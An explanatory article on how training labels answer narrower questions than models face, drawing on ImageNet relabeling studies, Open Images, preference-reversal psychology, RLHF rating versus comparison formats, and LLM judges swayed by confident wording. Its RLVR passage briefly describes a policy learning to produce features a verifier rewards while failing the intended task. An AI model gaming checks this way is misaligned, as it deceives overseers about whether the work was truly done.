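# When training labels answer a narrower question than the model is asked

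## What does it mean for a label to answer a narrower question than the model?

A training label is information that someone attaches to an example so that a machine learning model can learn from it, such as the word "terrier" beside a photograph, a mark showing which of two replies reads better, or a tick against a solved equation. Each label records the answer to a question, often an easier one than the finished model has to answer. For example, an annotator (a person, or a model standing in for one, who supplies labels or judgements for training) confirms that a photo shows a terrier, but the model trained on many such confirmations has to name the animal in a new photo.

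The verification question is the one the annotator or checking program actually answers when making a label. The task question is the one the trained model has to answer in use. The format gap is the difference between the two. For example, a waiter who asks a diner "Is the soup all right?" is asking a verification question, while the cook has to answer the task question, "What should I make for this guest?" Even if a hundred diners truthfully say the soup is all right, the cook still does not know whether they would have preferred the stew.

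*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a plainer contrast between "Is Paris the capital of France?", which tests recognition, and "What is the capital of France?", which tests recall. The researchers taught invented facts to eight open language models and tested both abilities during training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they learned to state it. When the researchers then replaced an answer with a new one, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new when asked yes or no. The study isn't direct evidence about human annotators, but it shows how a yes-or-no question can get a "yes" for each of two incompatible answers.

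### How labels are made and used

In supervised classification, each training example is labeled with a class from a fixed list, and the model learns to give that class a high probability. The model then picks one class from the whole list for each new example, but the annotators who labeled the training examples may not have made that choice. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how annotators for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, saw one class name at a time and marked the photos that contained an object of that class.

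Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's preferences between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise preferences, which are labels that record which of two responses is better; a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. In the last step, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers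 call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses; the base policy is the model before this training. The policy has to write a response itself, which is a broader task than the choice between finished responses that the preference labels record.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on the results of an automatic check. The policy writes several responses to a problem, and a verifier, which can be a program or a model, checks each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the sum of all primes below 20 as an example. A program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the response against unit tests, which are small checks with known inputs and outputs. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely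 and repeats the cycle, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. So the verification question is "Does the final answer match the key?" or "Do these tests pass?", and the task question is how to solve the problem. A response that passes the check but fails the intended task is a false positive.

### Where the two questions come apart

The most obvious way for a label to answer a narrower question is for the annotator to have fewer options than the model. *Q&A Label Learning* (Kawamoto and Uchida, 2023) compares asking "which one of these is it?" with asking "is it one of these?" about a short list of classes. Suppose a dog could be any of ten breeds and the list names three. If its breed is on the list, the "which" answer leaves one candidate and the yes-or-no answer leaves three. If not, both leave seven. The yes-or-no answer gives less information, so the model needs more labels.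 The paper proves that the model can still learn the right classification from enough of these labels, provided that the annotator has a single breed in mind and answers accordingly, and that the list is chosen at random.

A list of options can also reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without showing it the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The paper is about testing models, but labellers who pick from a list can also use differences between the options, which they couldn't do if they had to write the answer.

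Asking annotators to compare replies also narrows the question. If one reply gives seven times eight as 54 and another gives 71, an annotator can reasonably prefer 54, and the label will mark a wrong answer as the better one. Lambert notes that the preferred response is often incorrect, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong. A bare preference also leaves out how much better the preferred reply was, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of pairwise labels. Some annotation forms record the strength of a preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers have commonly reduced the result to a win or loss before training the reward model.

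Annotators and programs may also work from just part of what the task involves. An answer key covers only the last line of a solution. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that rewarding correct final answers is already a choice by the developer, and that a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. The InstructGPT contractors likewise had partial evidence. They had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess from the text what each customer wanted.

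A label can also cover a shorter stretch of time than the behaviour it is used to train. In the robot and video-game experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared clips of one to two seconds. The method adds up predicted scores over time, so short judgements can guide longer behaviour if what matters is visible within a clip. For chat models, annotators usually judge only the final reply of a conversation, and InstructGPT's training treated each reply as a complete episode. Consequences outside the conversation are harder to judge. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark replies as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

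### Why anyone asks the narrow question

People are asked to compare answers mostly because comparing takes little effort. Lambert observes that both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The contractors only had to recognise a backflip, which anyone could do, although few people could have steered the robot through one. The experiments also found that people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains.

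Annotators can also keep only a limited number of options in mind. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 24 breeds of terrier, and Tsipras and colleagues call it infeasible for untrained annotators to choose from the full list. They can at least read and answer a question about one breed.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. If a problem has one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposal by comparing the two. Chandak and colleagues show that checking can be harder than producing when many answers are acceptable. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ in structure can be very hard. Measurements on language models are mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than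 they had produced correct steps, with a few exceptions. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy at verifying and at generating was similar on two standard tests, with smaller models worse at verifying. Scoring probably explains part of the disagreement, because Chandak and colleagues gave credit only if a model accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, while *Hard2Verify* scored single steps. Where checking is as hard as producing, a narrow question saves little effort and the labels contain the checker's mistakes.

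### Errors that more votes cannot remove

Some labelling mistakes are slips. Suppose every annotator can recognise a spaniel, but each presses the wrong button 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of eleven votes is then wrong about 1% of the time, and with a hundred more votes the error is close to zero. The standard fix for this kind of random error is to collect more votes.

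Suppose a photo shows a small terrier. One group of annotators is asked "Is this a Norfolk terrier?", and 80% say yes. A second group is asked "Is this a Norwich terrier?" about the same photo, and 80% say yes. The breeds look very similar, but the dog cannot be a purebred example of both. A rule that keeps every label with a clear majority would accept either one, so the stored label depends on which breed the question named. A hundred more votes would not help, because they would only make both 80% estimates more precise. If the same people had answered both questions with these results, at least 60% would have said yes to both, which Kawamoto and Uchida's ideal annotator, who has a single breed in mind, would never do.

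The terrier label has a systematic error, meaning a labelling error that depends on some property of the item. A model can learn such an error, and collecting more votes does not remove it. Here the property is the resemblance between two breeds, and what the model learns about them depends on where the proposed names came from. If a search engine returned mostly show-ring pictures for "Norwich terrier", regardless of the dog's actual breed, the model could learn to treat a show ring as a sign of a Norwich terrier. Offering annotators both names at once would expose the problem. Those who know that Norwich terriers have upright ears would agree on one name, and the rest would split between the two, so the developers would at least learn that the label is unreliable.

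Research on human labelling and on verifiers separates random from systematic error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into item difficulty, annotators' lasting tendencies, and temporary noise such as tiredness. Collecting more votes averages out the noise, and a more varied group of annotators reduces the effect of personal tendencies, provided they don't all share the same ones. Neither step removes mistakes that nearly everyone makes because of the item. For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and systematic if it also depends on a feature such as the format or a keyword. The difference matters more in RLVR than in image labelling because a policy can learn to produce the feature that earns the reward.

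### A wrong label is not yet evidence of a format gap

Labels go wrong for many reasons unrelated to the breadth of the question. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and found five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. For example, a photo too blurred to show the ears will produce wrong breed labels however the question is worded. Agreement among annotators does not prove that labels are correct because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, annotators can all misread the concept in the same way.

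Better evidence comes from keeping the items fixed, changing the question, and checking whether the labels change. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment close to this. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language, then trained models on each of the five sets of labels. The design of the form affected the resulting models. Task design also affects language models used in place of annotators, though not always in the same direction as it affects people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), the same change to the task design lowered the rate at which people gave tweets a certain label by about six percentage points and raised the rate for language models by nearly three. These experiments show that the design of the form matters, but they do not isolate the effect of asking a yes-or-no question when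 the task calls for a name, or of asking "which is better?" when it calls for a good answer.

No single research field studies the format gap under one name. Chew and colleagues list five neighbouring literatures on human labels alone, including work on repairing noisy labels, statistical models of crowd workers, and studies of annotator disagreement. Gupta and Joshi describe the literature on verifier errors as scattered across communities that seldom cite one another. Davidson and colleagues find that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three things: recalling facts, solving problems, and making something of aesthetic merit. Treating mislabelled images of terriers, misleading preferences, and false positives as instances of one problem is therefore an inference across fields, and a result from one field must be tested in another before it counts as evidence there.

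## What did yes-or-no checking do to ImageNet and the models trained on it?

### How a photo got its label

ImageNet's makers set out to collect photos for most English nouns. In 2010 they started an annual image-recognition contest with only 1,000 classes, and researchers usually mean this smaller version when they write "ImageNet". The classes came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with "terrier" below "dog". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers never included both a class and one of its subclasses, so that the classes would not overlap.

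The team then searched for each class by name on several search engines and in several languages, adding the name of the parent class to some queries, as in "whippet dog". A photo could enter the collection only under the class being searched for, so one that came up in the whippet search could only be labeled a whippet.

Annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then marked the matching photos in a grid, one class at a time. They were instructed to ignore clutter and other objects, but weren't told what the other 999 classes were. A photo stayed in the collection if a large enough majority marked it. An annotator who recognised a greyhound among the whippets could leave it unmarked, but could not give it a different label.

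### Asking about every plausible name

Tsipras and colleagues tested how well this filter could catch a wrong label. They took 10,000 photos, ten per class, from the validation set, the 50,000 labelled photos researchers use to test models. For each photo, they collected the top five guesses from each of ten models and added the official label, which gave about 14 different names per photo. They then repeated the original question for each name separately, showing each grid of 48 photos to nine annotators.

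A photo's selection frequency for a name is the share of annotators who mark the photo as containing the named object. Tsipras and colleagues credit this measure to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original process as closely as they could.

Annotators marked another name at least as often as the official one on nearly 40% of the photos, and at least half as often on more than 70%. These figures are not error rates, because "monitor" and "desk" are both correct for a photo of a monitor on a desk. But photos with several objects can't explain the whole result. The team found 2,156 such photos, so even if all of them were in the 40%, well over a thousand photos of a single object would remain. Annotators accepted as many as ten names for some photos in which they saw only one object.

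The team then asked new annotators a different question. Each annotator saw a photo with the few names that had done well in the first round, picked one name for each distinct object, and said which object was the main one. The team ran this task on 6,761 photos, leaving out mainly those where the official label had already won easily.

Annotators now selected far fewer names for the main object, partly because the instructions required each person to choose one name per object even when unsure. Nine people could still have chosen many different names, but they mostly agreed, though not necessarily on the right name.

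In 650 of the 2,156 photos with several objects, most annotators in the second task chose a main object other than the one named by the official label. Across all the photos, their choice matched the official label only about 80% of the time, although that label was always among the options.

Tsipras and colleagues point out a possible bias in the selection frequencies. An earlier group of annotators had already confirmed every ImageNet photo's official label by majority vote, but no one had screened the other names this way. A low frequency is therefore more likely to be due to an unlucky draw of annotators for an official label than for another name. The measured frequencies of official labels may be too low, which would make the 40% too high. The team repeated the analysis with five annotators instead of nine, which should have made the bias worse, but the results barely changed. This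 bias does not affect the second task.

A statistical bias of this kind can greatly affect measured accuracy. Existing models' accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the test set that Recht and colleagues built than on the original. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites later work that traces the difference to a bias that the rebuilding process accidentally introduced.

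### What the models learned from the labels

Researchers usually score a model on ImageNet by its accuracy, the share of photos for which its first guess matches the official label. Tsipras and colleagues found that every model they tested was about ten percentage points less accurate on photos with several objects. The difference almost disappeared when they accepted the name of any object in the photo, because the models had often named an object other than the labeled one.

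When most annotators chose something other than the official label as a photo's main object, models still matched the official label much more often than they would have by recognising every object and picking one at random. For example, ImageNet's photos of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent. People tend to choose "military uniform", which is also a class, but models still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models use a pattern in the dataset: uniforms are common in photos labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmets are rare in photos labelled "military uniform". This pattern helps a model match the official label, but not identify what a person would consider the main object.

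Beyer and colleagues measured the same effect by comparing real models with an imaginary one that picks at random from all the correct names for a photo. Photos of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk too, so the imaginary model would give the official answer, "desktop computer", only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 gave that answer 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, an older model, gave it 60.0% of the time. For convertibles, which appear with car wheels and grilles, the imaginary model would score 73.0%, and the best real one scored 97.6%.

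A model could also beat random guessing by naming the most prominent object, even if it had learned nothing about how the labels were produced. The disputed photos in the study by Tsipras and colleagues make this explanation less likely, because each one's official label names an object that most people did not consider the main one.

For some pairs of classes, annotators often accepted both names for photos of either class, so the labels depended heavily on what the search engines had returned. Models could still tell some of these pairs apart, probably because the two searches had returned mostly correct photos. For other pairs, even the best models had an accuracy below 40%, and none did much better than chance at choosing between the two names. Tsipras and colleagues infer from this pattern that the searches had mixed up the photos of these classes and that the annotators could not sort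 them out, but they did not check the original searches.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels in the validation set, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 errors. The team then tested 34 models on the photos for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first at matching the old, wrong labels and 29th at matching the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking on the validation set as a whole.

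This fits the idea that larger models learn the patterns in labelling errors more closely, but Northcutt and colleagues say that their data can't separate this from other causes, such as developers tuning models on the validation set. The corrections could also favour models that make similar guesses to ResNet-50, because the replacement names that workers saw came from its predictions.

### Which errors come from the question?

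Some of ImageNet's errors need no expertise to correct. Beyer and colleagues show a photo of a feather boa with the official label "quill" and a school bus with the label "passenger car". Most people can recognise a school bus, but an annotator asked only whether the photo shows a "passenger car" may reasonably say yes. The error comes from the question, so showing both names would probably fix the label.

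Other errors remain even when annotators can see all the names, because they can't tell some classes apart, which is common with animals. When Beyer and colleagues combined their annotators' votes on animal photos, they counted the official label as an extra vote because some of the original labels drew indirectly on expert websites. A search result for a rare bird could therefore be more reliable than the people who checked it.

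The class list causes a third kind of error. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". WordNet lists these names separately, but annotators can't reliably sort photos into two classes that look the same. Tsipras and colleagues also found overlaps in the Wikipedia links that annotators saw for such pairs.

Giving each photo only one label would cause trouble even with experts and a perfect class list. An expert who sees a hammer, a screwdriver and a power drill would still have to leave out two of them. The contest's organisers tried to allow for this by counting a model as correct if any of its five best guesses matched the official label. Tsipras and colleagues found that this mostly forgave real mistakes. Among the photos that recent models got right only because of the extra guesses, the first guess named another object in the photo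 only about 20% of the time.

Published totals of wrong labels don't separate these causes. The best evidence that the question had its own effect comes from comparing the two tasks that Tsipras and colleagues ran. Both used non-expert annotators and the same class list. In the second, annotators saw the options together and accepted fewer names for the main object, even though they could name several objects.

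Choosing from a short list also causes errors when the right name is missing. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, annotators could choose the official label, one suggested replacement, both or neither. Crowd workers spent 5 seconds on each photo and experts spent 67. The two groups rejected almost the same share of the official labels, 42% and 41%. But crowd workers chose the replacement for 25% of the photos and experts for only 18%, because experts answered "neither" more often. Northcutt and colleagues think the experts may have known a better name than either option.

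### Relabelling the test photos

When Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in 2020, annotators still said whether each name applied to a photo, but they saw up to eight names at once and could answer "maybe". Five people judged each set of names. The team skipped about half of the photos because all of its models agreed with the official label, so any mistakes the models shared with the label stayed in. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 photos; the other 3,163 photos had none.

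Progress was smaller when measured by the new labels, especially among the stronger models. A gain of one percentage point on the official labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Several models from 2020 already matched the new labels better than ImageNet's official labels did.

In the same year, for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) asked trained people to label 40,000 photos from the original and rebuilt test sets, giving a photo more than one label where needed. Five of these people then took the full test with all 1,000 classes. Only the newest models of 2020 did as well as the best of the five.

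This kind of relabelling usually starts from names that models have predicted, so it can become outdated when a better model predicts a new one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes that a strong model made on the photos Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. In 221 cases, the model predicted a name that no earlier model had, so nobody had judged it and the scoring counted it as wrong. A panel of five experts decided that 140 of these were not mistakes. For example, the model predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel that ImageNet calls "dough".

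The panel judged nearly half of the 676 answers correct. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were obvious, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, so wrong labels did not explain all of the model's failures.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the newest relabelling of the whole validation set. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, so they usually saw easily confused classes together. Before labelling, they looked through the photos of each class and wrote a working definition. Models suggested some class names, but the annotators could use any of the 1,000. The team found that about 12% of the official labels are wrong, 33.3% of the photos need several labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reported an earlier relabelling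 of 625 classes, in which about 5% of the photos showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

Even this project had to change its question along the way. The team first asked annotators to label every object in a photo, but some objects were so small that people found them only by zooming in. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team asked for the objects that a person notices immediately. The share of photos with several labels differs widely between relabelling projects, as the figures that Volkov and colleagues collected show:

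| Project | Annotators' task | Photos with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Judge up to eight names shown together | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | Judge names that models had predicted | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Pick one name per object from a short list | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Mark the objects that stand out, using any class | 33.3% |

The projects also used different annotators and covered different photos, so the task explains only part of the spread. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two relabellings that cover all 50,000 photos, ReImageNet and the one by Beyer and colleagues. For 86% of the photos, the two agree on whether the official label is right. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the official labels are wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under Beyer and colleagues' relabelling.

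ReImageNet also shows a difference between models trained on ImageNet's labels and general-purpose models. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, was right on 96.9% of the photos with a single object class and a correct official label. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026, was right on 80.9%. When the official label was wrong, EVA-02 fell to 35.6% and GPT-5.4 to 46.1%. We would expect this reversal if EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits. But ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from general-purpose models while checking their work, which may have biased the new labels in favour of such models.

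Wrong labels also affect tests that researchers build from ImageNet. To make a harder test, researchers often keep the photos that current models get wrong. Guo found 1,892 validation photos that 66 models all got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of photo such a test is meant to contain. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this kind, none of the accepted answers is correct for 32% of the photos taken from ImageNet. Careful selection by people may prevent this. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked clear photos of single objects from those the models had got wrong, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

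### Open Images keeps the "no" answers

ImageNet records one "yes" per photo, and researchers usually treat every other class as absent. Open Images, a collection of 9.2 million photos from Flickr, stores both "yes" and "no" answers and treats every class that nobody checked as unknown. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Open Images Dataset V4* that the team at Google downloaded the photos without searching for particular classes, so no photo started with a label taken from a search query. Image classifiers then produced candidate labels from a list of 19,794 classes, and people checked whether each candidate was in the photo.

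For any one photo, the labels don't show whether most classes are present. Training photos with checked labels average 2.4 "yes" and 2.6 "no" answers each. Two experts searched 100 photos for objects from 600 common classes and found that the stored labels covered only 43% of the classes present, or 59% when tiny and mostly hidden objects were excluded. But the scoring ignores a model's guess if nobody has checked that class for the photo, so a correct but unchecked answer like "bagel" would not count as a mistake.

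The "no" answers also help in training. Kuznetsova and colleagues compared a model that learned from them with one that treated every unconfirmed class as absent. The two did about equally well when few photos had been checked, but the model that learned from the "no" answers did clearly better when many had been.

Annotators for Open Images still judged one name at a time, and some of the resulting errors look like ImageNet's. After people had confirmed a class, other annotators drew boxes around the objects. An expert who reviewed more than 26,000 boxes found the wrong class in only 1.1% of them. But the class was wrong in 86% of the boxes for bidets, which annotators had confused with toilets, and in 55% of those for cellos, which they had confused with violins. Kuznetsova and colleagues attribute these errors to cultural differences. Showing annotators the names "bidet" and "toilet" side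 by side might prevent such errors.

Changing the question also affects the labels in Open Images, even when no options are added. Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, asked one group whether a label such as "bird" applied to a photo, and another group whether a machine's answer about that label was correct. The two groups' verdicts, which required a two-thirds majority, differed for 35.8% of 8,326 photo-label pairs. Only 15 of these pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no; the others moved into or out of the "ambiguous" category. The pairs were unusually difficult, and the second group also saw the machine's answer, so the question's wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

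## Do people judge the same answers differently when the question changes?

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Psychologists showed that people's judgements can depend on the question decades before anyone trained a chat model. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between two bets, for several pairs of bets. About an hour later, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. One pair was:

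- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars

On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 dollars, and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 dollars. Across six pairs of this kind, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

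Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and then don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and give the odds more weight. This account fits the prices students set, which were $3.56 above the average payout for the long shots but very close to it for the safe bets.

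Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which random mistakes cause every reversal, and the best-fitting version predicted equal numbers of both kinds of reversal. Reversals also occurred, though less often, when 14 students played for real money.

Such answers can lose people money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at 6 dollars and the safe bet at 3.80, but would rather play the safe bet. A dealer can sell the student the long shot for 6 dollars, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 3.80. The student has then lost 2.20 dollars and has neither bet. The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the dealer, and two refused to change any. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals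 among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

When people choose, they also give extra weight to whatever they consider most important, as Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing value that would make two options equally good. Suppose a shopper cares most about sound and picks 120-dollar headphones over a duller-sounding pair for 60. When asked what price would make the better pair exactly as attractive as the cheaper one, the same shopper might say 90 dollars, which implies that 120 was too much. The follow-up study *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that judgements on a rating scale fell between choosing and matching.

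People's judgments also depend on whether they see the options together. Hsee (1996) described two used music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in new condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. As Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) recounts, people who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. The number of entries is hard for most people to judge without a second dictionary for comparison.

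Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with a set of 24 intact dishes and a larger set that contained the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, while people who saw both favoured the larger. Hsee explained this with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that people who judge an option alone often rely on what is easy to evaluate instead of what is important. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with similar reversals and explained them the same way.

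This work doesn't favour either format for training labels. Most chat users read a single reply, so an annotator who rates one reply is in a similar position. But that annotator may miss that the reply leaves out half the answer, which comparing it with a second reply could make obvious.

### Rating replies and comparing them

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both formats on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and turned the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner. The percentages below are shares of all 500 pairs.

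| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 better | Comparison: response 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and the comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. If they had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 33% of the time, given how often each result occurred.

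Most of the disagreement involves ties. For 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Both formats gave a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, but different ones in about a third of those cases. The forms probably caused some of the ties. Raters gave many responses the top score of 7, so two good responses often came out equal, while people using the comparison form were instructed to use the "equal" option sparingly.

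Annotators' comments on one pair of responses suggest how the winner can change when people rate responses instead of comparing them. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules. Both responses broke some of the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the second response, and one of the two explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was "kind of boring". Raters who saw the second response alone checked it against the rules and gave it scores of 1, 2 and 2. The first response got 4, 4 and 5.

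### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Annotators disagree even when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's verdict on each pair with the majority verdict of the other three, all using the comparison format, and found 62.7% agreement. They counted a tie on one side and a winner on the other as half an agreement. Scoring the table above by the same rule raises the agreement between ratings and comparisons from 40.6% to 63.1%. Chance would give about 56% under this rule.

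People who answered different questions agreed about as often (63.1%) as people who answered the same one (62.7%). The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is agreement between two combined verdicts and the second is agreement between a combined verdict and a single person's, which is noisier. Two combined verdicts in the same format would probably have agreed more often. Still, the 40.6% alone is weak evidence that the format changed anyone's judgement. Different people also worked in each format, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the groups.

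Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats. The same judge answered both questions, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. The formats agreed on 42% of the pairs, compared with 38% expected by chance. But GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of these pairs. When the researchers asked for each comparison a second time with the responses in the opposite order, its verdict changed for 47% of the pairs, which they recorded as ties.

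Their training experiment gives better evidence of a systematic difference. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they drew 64 responses from Alpaca and kept the one that each reward model scored highest (best-of-64). People judged these responses against those from an older OpenAI model. If the two formats had differed only by random noise, the noise should largely have averaged out over tens of thousands of labels, and neither reward model should have done better under its own format.

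Alpaca alone won 33.9% of comparisons. Selecting responses with the comparison-trained reward model raised this by 11.2 percentage points, and selecting them with the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5 for the ratings-trained model.

The two reward models also used different training methods, which could have caused the difference in results. To check this, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models the same way, this time with GPT-3.5 judging the results. The comparison-trained model still won under comparisons, by 47.3% to 45%, and lost under ratings, by 42% to 46%. This suggests that the two kinds of labels contain different information about what makes a good response. It also means a developer who tests a model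 in the same format used to train it may overestimate the improvement.

### Model judges and confident wording

Many developers now use language models as annotators. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chat responses a model judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more confident, more learned or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors alone. On average across four open models, the preference changed in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, and in 9% when it scored each one separately.

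In a second test, judges had to consider only whether a response followed three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both responses in each pair followed all the rules and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges who scored the responses separately gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, while judges who compared them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

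When one response broke some of the rules, judges could usually identify the better one, whether they compared the two responses or scored them separately. After the researchers made the worse response sound more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. This makes it less likely that separate scoring looks robust only because judges give most responses the same score and so have few preferences to change.

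Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers can also help. They used 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs of chat responses. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
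|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Every judge did worse on the misleading pairs when comparing answers, but GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four on those pairs, lost only about two points. All four models are now old, so the table can't show how large the effect is for current ones.

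On the ordinary pairs, every judge did better when comparing the two responses than when scoring them separately. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because the human verdicts were also comparisons and a judge that compares is answering the same question people did. Separate scores may also produce too many ties when two responses are similarly good.

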